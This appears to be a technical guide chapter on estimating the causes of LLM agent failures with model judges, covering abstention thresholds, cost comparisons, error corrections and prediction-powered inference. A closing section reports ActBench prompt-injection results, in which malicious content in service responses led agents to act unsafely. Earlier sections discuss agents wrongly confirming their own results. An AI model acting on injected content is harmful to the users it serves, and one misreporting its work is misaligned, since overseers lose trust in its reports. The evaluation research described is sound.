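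Changing the agent sometimes does little harm to calibration. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a model that predicts partway through a coding run whether the run will succeed. Across ten agents absent from the model's training data, calibration errors did not differ broadly, but two combinations of agent and predicted outcome had persistent gaps of about 14 and 11 points. This evidence is only indirect, because predicting an outcome is easier than finding a cause. Still, it suggests checking each new agent on a small labelled sample before deciding whether to keep the old calibration.

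### Declining to give a diagnosis

A set of candidate steps helps a developer little when it covers most of the run, and it is misleading when no single step was decisive. The judge should abstain in both cases, but allowing "unsure" as an answer does not ensure that it will. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, but the two models that agreed best with the physicians never abstained.

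A team can instead impose abstention by accepting only diagnoses above a confidence threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) did this for judges that choose the better of two answers, with a guarantee on how often accepted choices match the human majority. It also described passing uncertain cases along a cascade of judge models. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set such a threshold for judges that grade factual answers. They limit the error rate among the accepted verdicts by calculating how high the true rate could plausibly be, given the errors on held-out labels. If m verdicts pass the threshold and w of them are wrong, the upper limit with 95% confidence is

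U = the 95th percentile of a Beta(w + 1, m − w) distribution

and the threshold is acceptable if U is no higher than the chosen cap. Here is how this might look for a diagnosing judge with 200 labelled failures and a cap of 20%:

| Confidence needed | Diagnoses accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 14 | 14% | 21% |
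| 0.7 | 150 | 39 | 26% | 33% |

Only the strictest threshold passes, so the judge would give a diagnosis in 30% of runs and abstain in the rest. The limit holds for a threshold chosen in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one weakens it. Badshah and colleagues address this problem with a stricter variant. A simple alternative is to fix a short list of thresholds beforehand, test them from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Small samples are a harder constraint. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, certifying a 20% cap takes 14 accepted diagnoses, a 10% cap takes 29, and a 5% cap takes 59.

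In Badshah and colleagues' tests, the average error rate stayed at or below the cap in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, but the share of verdicts accepted varied widely. When a Qwen3-8B judge graded the same model's answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 74% of its verdicts were accepted under a 20% cap, 49% under a 15% cap and 4% under a 10% cap. These figures are for 1,000 calibration labels. With 200 labels, the share accepted under the 20% cap fell to 55%.

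Many of the accepted verdicts came from a second attempt. When the judge was uncertain, it searched the web and graded the answer again, abstaining only if it was still uncertain. Without the search, it would have accepted 5% of verdicts under the 20% cap. A diagnosing judge could instead consult a fuller record, such as the agents' inputs or the full result of a tool call that the log had shortened. Extra evidence doesn't always help, since the search made judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

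All of this concerns true-or-false verdicts, which judges often get right. They may get too few diagnoses right to leave enough good cases to accept. In the invented example from the confidence discussion, even diagnoses stated at 0.9 confidence were right only 60% of the time, so no threshold would have met a 20% cap on errors, and the judge should have abstained on every run. Abstaining that often at least makes it clear that the judge is weak, whereas a large set of candidate steps with valid coverage can hide this.

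### Replay, review or an immediate fix

If a failure matters, it still needs a diagnosis when the judge abstains. Replay suits failures where the judge has a plausible correction and the environment can be restored. People should handle runs that can't be replayed, suspected defects in the task, disputes about what the agent should have done, and failures where the proposed correction failed on replay. There may be many failures of this last kind, since in 35% of ReplayRCA's failures the thirteen models' corrections had an average causal repair below 20 points.

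The right threshold for acting without either check depends on how heavily interventions are penalized relative to their benefit. Canale and Soulis measure both in the same units. In their second test, a supervising model watches a run in progress and may replace one irreversible action, with a penalty of 5 points of success rate for doing so. Over 87 runs, 25 of which would have succeeded without intervention, Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened 61 times. It raised the success rate by about 33 points on average, against an average penalty of about 3.5 points. The five supervisors ranked the same at every penalty tested between 0 and 20 points.

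For a team choosing between replay, review and an immediate fix, the price matters more. Suppose that a person needs half an hour to review a failed run, which costs $40, and still gets 10% of causes wrong. A wrong fix costs $200 in wasted engineering and repeated failures. A replay with its placebo costs $10 and, to keep the example simple, always gives the right verdict. If it rejects the correction, the run goes to a person. When the judge's correction works with probability p, the expected costs are:

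- immediate fix: (1 − p) × $200
- review: $40 + 0.1 × $200 = $60
- replay first: $10 + (1 − p) × $60

| Calibrated chance that the correction works | Immediate fix | Review | Replay first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $10 | $60 | $13 | Immediate fix |
| 80% | $40 | $60 | $22 | Replay first |
| 50% | $100 | $60 | $40 | Replay first |
| 10% | $180 | $60 | $64 | Review |

Applying the fix immediately is cheapest when confidence in the diagnosis is above about 93%, review is cheapest below about 17%, and replay is cheapest in between. If the environment can't be restored, replay isn't possible, and the fix is cheaper than review above 70%. If a wrong fix costs $2,000, which is plausible for a change to a payment system, the team should apply a fix without replay only above 99.4%. A labelled set of a few hundred failures can't support that level of confidence.

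These thresholds apply to each diagnosis, while a cap on errors applies to the accepted group as a whole. A group can meet a 20% cap because most of its diagnoses are nearly certain to be correct, even though some have no more than a 50% chance of being correct.

People should also review a small random sample of the accepted diagnoses. If they review only the runs on which the judge abstained, all new labels will come from hard cases and will be unsuitable for the next calibration.

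## Estimating how common each cause is

Developers usually fix kinds of failure rather than single runs, so they combine a judge's diagnoses into estimates such as "30% of failures were planning errors". Such an estimate can be far off even if most of the diagnoses are right, because the judge's mistakes may not cancel out.

Suppose planning errors caused 20 of 100 failures. The judge detects 14 of the 20 but also reports a planning error in 16 of the other 80 runs. It is right about planning in 78 of the 100 runs, but it reports 30 planning errors instead of 20, and 16 of those 30 are false. The total would have been correct if the judge had raised only 6 false alarms, because they would have offset its 6 misses.

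A team therefore needs to know the direction in which its judge errs. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) warns that agreement between model judges can hide errors in one direction, and recommends using a human-labelled sample that includes hard cases.

### Totals from the MAST taxonomy

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy from UC Berkeley, is a common basis for such totals. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design (such as repeating steps), misalignment between agents (such as ignoring another agent's input) and task verification (such as stopping too early). Its developers derived the modes from 150 runs. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 runs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The developers then used a model to label more than 1,600 runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult a stronger model, cites 94% agreement between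 the labelling model and experts, with a kappa of 0.77.

Even with those figures, the totals could contain large errors. If the model and the experts apply modes equally often, and the model is equally good at all 14, the figures imply that it finds about 81% of the modes that are present and wrongly reports about 3.5% of those that are absent. The model would then report a mode in about 5% of runs when it actually occurs in 2%, and in about 42% of runs when it occurs in half.

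Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to 310 runs on IT-Bench, where agents diagnose faults in cloud systems. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) report in a later version of the analysis, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, that step repetition occurred in over 90% of the *successful* runs by one model, Kimi-K2. A developer who looked only at failed runs would find repetition in nearly all of them and might try to eliminate it, although an agent often has good reason to check the same metric twice.

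To see whether a mode is associated with failure, a team has to compare its rate in failed runs with its rate in successful ones. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, give these rates for incorrect verification, where an agent wrongly confirms its own result:

| Model behind the agent | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
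|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Step repetition shows the opposite pattern for Gemini 3 Flash, appearing in 59% of failed runs and 71% of successful ones. Incorrect verification is clearly the better warning sign, but its higher rate in failed runs doesn't show that it caused the failures. An agent that confirms a wrong answer has verified incorrectly almost by definition, whatever made the answer wrong. Hard tasks may also produce both more incorrect verification and more failures. Comparing runs of the same task helps account for difficulty, and rerunning the agent with changed verification would directly test whether verification affects failure. Sebin and colleagues list incorrect verification as both a fatal flaw and a recoverable one, so their lists are not a safe guide to what to fix first.

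A cause's percentage also depends on whether it is a share of runs or of labels. The failed IT-Bench runs averaged 2.6 to 5.3 failure modes each, depending on the model, so incorrect verification occurred in most of these runs but made up only 18% to 25% of their labels. Jha and colleagues report an overall share of 9.1% for incorrect verification in their runs, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Their overall shares match the ones published with MAST for other agents. They use these shares to argue that their new design removes over two thirds of observed failures, but they would need totals from their own runs to support that.

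### Correcting the share of one cause

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It needs two error rates from runs that people have also labelled. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of runs with the cause in which the judge reports it. Specificity, q₀, is the share of runs without the cause in which the judge doesn't report it. If the true share is θ, the judge's reported share p will on average be

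p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

where the first term is the correct reports and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In the planning example, sensitivity is 14/20 = 0.7 and specificity is 64/80 = 0.8, so a reported 30% becomes (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 20%. If the developers improve the agent's planning and the reported share falls to 25%, the corrected share falls to 10%. The fix has therefore halved the share, although the reported figure fell by only a sixth.

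With these error rates, the judge overstates the frequency of any cause with a true share below 40% and understates that of any cause with a share above 40%. Ranking causes by raw totals will therefore tend to make common and rare causes look closer in frequency than they are.

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same across the groups being compared, but they may differ. For example, a fix to the agent could remove the obvious planning errors and leave the subtle ones, which would lower the judge's sensitivity. In *Ask Your Advisor*, people checked ten runs from each of four agent setups. The judge's main label matched theirs in all ten runs for two setups, eight for a third and seven for the fourth. Ten runs per setup are too few to establish a difference, but a team comparing two versions of an agent should still label some runs from each.

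### The interval, and when the correction becomes unstable

The corrected share is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are themselves estimates. For n runs that the judge has read, and m₁ labelled runs with the cause and m₀ without it, the approximate variance is

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

and its square root is the standard error. Take 1,000 failures that only the judge has read and a random sample of 200 that people have labelled, 40 of them planning errors. The raw 30% would seem accurate to within 3 points. The corrected 20% has an interval from about 7% to 33%. Lee and colleagues also add a success and a failure to each labelled group before calculating, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples but barely changes it here.

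The main problem is a small denominator. At a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.8, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one point in the reported share becomes an error of five points in the corrected share. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge reports the cause equally often whether or not it is present, and no correction is possible. Rare causes are hard to estimate even with a better judge. At a true share of 5%, a judge with the original error rates reports 22.5%, mostly false alarms, and an error of 3 points in its specificity shifts the corrected share by almost 6 points. The corrected share can also be negative. The team can set a negative estimate to zero, but should still report the upper end of the interval.

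With this judge, the 200 human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate, 20% with an interval of about ±5.5 points, compared with ±13 for the correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise, assuming unlimited judge labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% in the most favourable case, a cause that accounts for half of the failures. The threshold rises to about 89% for a 20% cause and about 93% for a 10% cause. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the threshold, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Few judges that diagnose agent failures are likely to be this accurate.

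The correction is more useful for tracking changes. When a team subtracts one corrected share from another, specificity drops out of the numerator:

θ_before − θ_after = (p_before − p_after) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

With 1,000 failures before the fix, 1,000 after it and the same 200 labels, the 10-point improvement has an interval of about ±8 points. That is narrow enough to conclude that the share fell, provided the error rates haven't changed. Later comparisons can reuse the labels.

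### Several causes at once

The single-cause formula treats all other causes as one group. This goes wrong when the judge confuses some causes more than others, as in this invented breakdown of the 100 failures:

| | 20 planning errors | 40 tool errors | 40 verification errors | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge reports planning** | 14 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| **Judge reports tools** | 2 | 32 | 4 | 38 |
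| **Judge reports verification** | 4 | 4 | 24 | 32 |

Suppose the developers now fix half of the verification errors and nothing else. The judge had been mistaking 30% of those errors for planning errors, so its planning total falls from 30 to 24, although all 20 planning errors are still there. Because 24 is still 30% of the remaining 80 failures, the single-cause formula again gives a corrected share of 20%, which is now only 16 planning errors. The fix therefore wrongly appears to have removed four planning errors.

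A confusion matrix M avoids this by keeping the causes apart. Its entry M_ab is the share of runs with true cause b for which the judge reports cause a. If r lists the reported shares and θ the true ones, then

r = Mθ, so θ = M⁻¹r

The first row of M, for planning, is 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. Solving the three equations after the fix gives a planning share of 25%, which correctly comes to 20 of the 80 failures. Corrected shares are worth converting to counts after any fix, because removing one cause raises the shares of all the others.

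Estimating the matrix takes many labels. A judge that picks one main MAST mode per run has 14 × 13 = 182 error rates, too many to estimate from 200 labelled failures. If several modes can apply to the same run, each mode needs its own sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge sorting 1,000 items into six review grades, with 200 labels. The judge put 312 items in a grade that should have had 250. The correction reduced the count to 265 but raised its standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. They suggest merging rare categories.

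A single overall error rate can't replace the matrix, because a judge's reliability can vary widely between categories. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), judges classified 600 answers to reasoning problems in two independent passes. The two passes agreed on 71.3% of answers overall, but on 82.2% in one failure category, 7.7% in another and none in a third. Two people using the same taxonomy had reached a kappa of 0.906, so models may label answers inconsistently even when people can apply the categories consistently.

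A team can get an interval for each cause by bootstrapping both the labelled runs and the judge's other reports, then recalculating the matrix and the corrected shares for each of a few thousand draws. The interval for a cause is the middle 95% of its results. If many draws give negative shares or a matrix with no usable inverse, there are too many categories for the data.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

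Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People label a random sample of n failures, the judge labels the same sample, and it also labels N others. The estimated share is

θ = λ · (judge's share in the N others) + (people's share in the sample) − λ · (judge's share in the sample)

where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the judge counts. At λ = 0 the judge is ignored. At λ = 1 the estimate is the judge's total plus the average difference between people and judge.

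Suppose people find planning errors in 21% of the 200 sampled failures. The judge reports them in 32% of the sample and 30% of the other 1,000 failures, so the sample probably contains slightly more planning errors than the rest. With λ = 0.32, the estimate moves from 21% to 20.4%. The judge's tendency to overreport cancels out because it affects both of the judge's percentages.

The team chooses λ to minimise the variance, which gives a weak judge little weight. The table compares the methods for a true share of 20%, using 200 human labels and 1,000 other failures:

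| Method | Judge with sensitivity 0.7, specificity 0.8 | Judge with sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | ±13 points | ±4.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±5.1 points | ±3.7 points |

The weaker judge adds about as much information as 38 extra human labels, and the stronger one adds about as much as 256. If λ were fixed at 1, the weaker judge would widen the interval to ±7 points.

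Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, used a version of this method to choose between ways of rewriting search queries for an Indian shopping application, with 100 human-labelled queries and about 8,400 labelled only by the judge. The method identified the best option, and a live test confirmed it. More judge labels don't make up for too few human ones. On a public dataset with 30 human labels, adding 300 labels from Claude 3 Sonnet lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.45 points, but adding 60,000 instead left it at 4.45.

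Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the same mix of failures as the unlabeled ones. If a team reused labels from before the planning fix with λ = 1, it would subtract the old 10-point bias from the new 25% and get 15% instead of the correct 10%. Correcting with sensitivity and specificity handles this case because it allows the true share to change. For a single estimate, prediction-powered inference on a fresh random sample is usually better.

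### When the judge misses most defects

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automated judging with human review of a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of test conversations, people found 9 recurring problems, and the automated quality gate caught 2 of them (22%, interval 6% to 55%). Across the pooled batches, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects.

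The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate reported far fewer because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The judge's scoring categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation) were also too narrow. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart under brand voice. As a result, brand voice made up 43 of the 74 entries in its log of problems (58%), but only 7 of the 30 recurring problems that people identified (23%). The two percentages count different things, but anyone who set priorities from the log would have worked on the agent's tone even though customers couldn't confirm their orders.

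A confusion matrix cannot correct this log because the judge had no category for half of the 30 problems. The rows for those kinds of problems would contain only zeros, so the matrix would have no inverse. The team first has to add the missing categories, or at least "other", and have the judge reread the conversations.

Missed defects also make the agent look better than it is. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and no false alarms, a reported defect rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. Zhang, Wang and Lei estimate a true rate of between 29% and 56% under a range of assumptions. These figures are only illustrative, because the sensitivity comes from counting recurring problems rather than conversations, nobody measured the specificity, and the tests deliberately favoured difficult orders. A reported rate of zero can't be corrected when the gate may be unable to detect the defects.

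Human annotators also miss defects. When two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and 8 conversations were on both lists. Most of the differences were real defects that one annotator had overlooked. Any correction based on human labels will reproduce these omissions, so at least part of the labelled sample needs a second reader.

### Shares that reflect how the benchmark was built

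A total can be misleading even when every label is right. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp traced the sources of successful attacks in ActBench, which tests whether malicious content can make agents act unsafely. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where an attack worked, the malicious content had arrived in a response from an online service, rather than through local files, memory or tool descriptions. That share makes service responses look like the most dangerous channel.

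The benchmark put the attack in a service response in 225 of the 266 task pairs with a known channel, or 84.6%. Service responses account for almost the same share of successful attacks. Attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates per attempt, 57.9% through service responses and 56.5% through local sources. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either channel is more dangerous.

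To estimate how common a cause is, a team should divide the number of failures it produced by the number of opportunities it had to occur. If 80% of an agent's test tasks involve refunds, refund mistakes may account for most of its failures even if it handles refunds better than any other task. For each type of task, the team should report how many the agent attempted and what share failed from each cause. To predict which cause will matter most in production, it should weight those rates by how often real customers bring each type of task.
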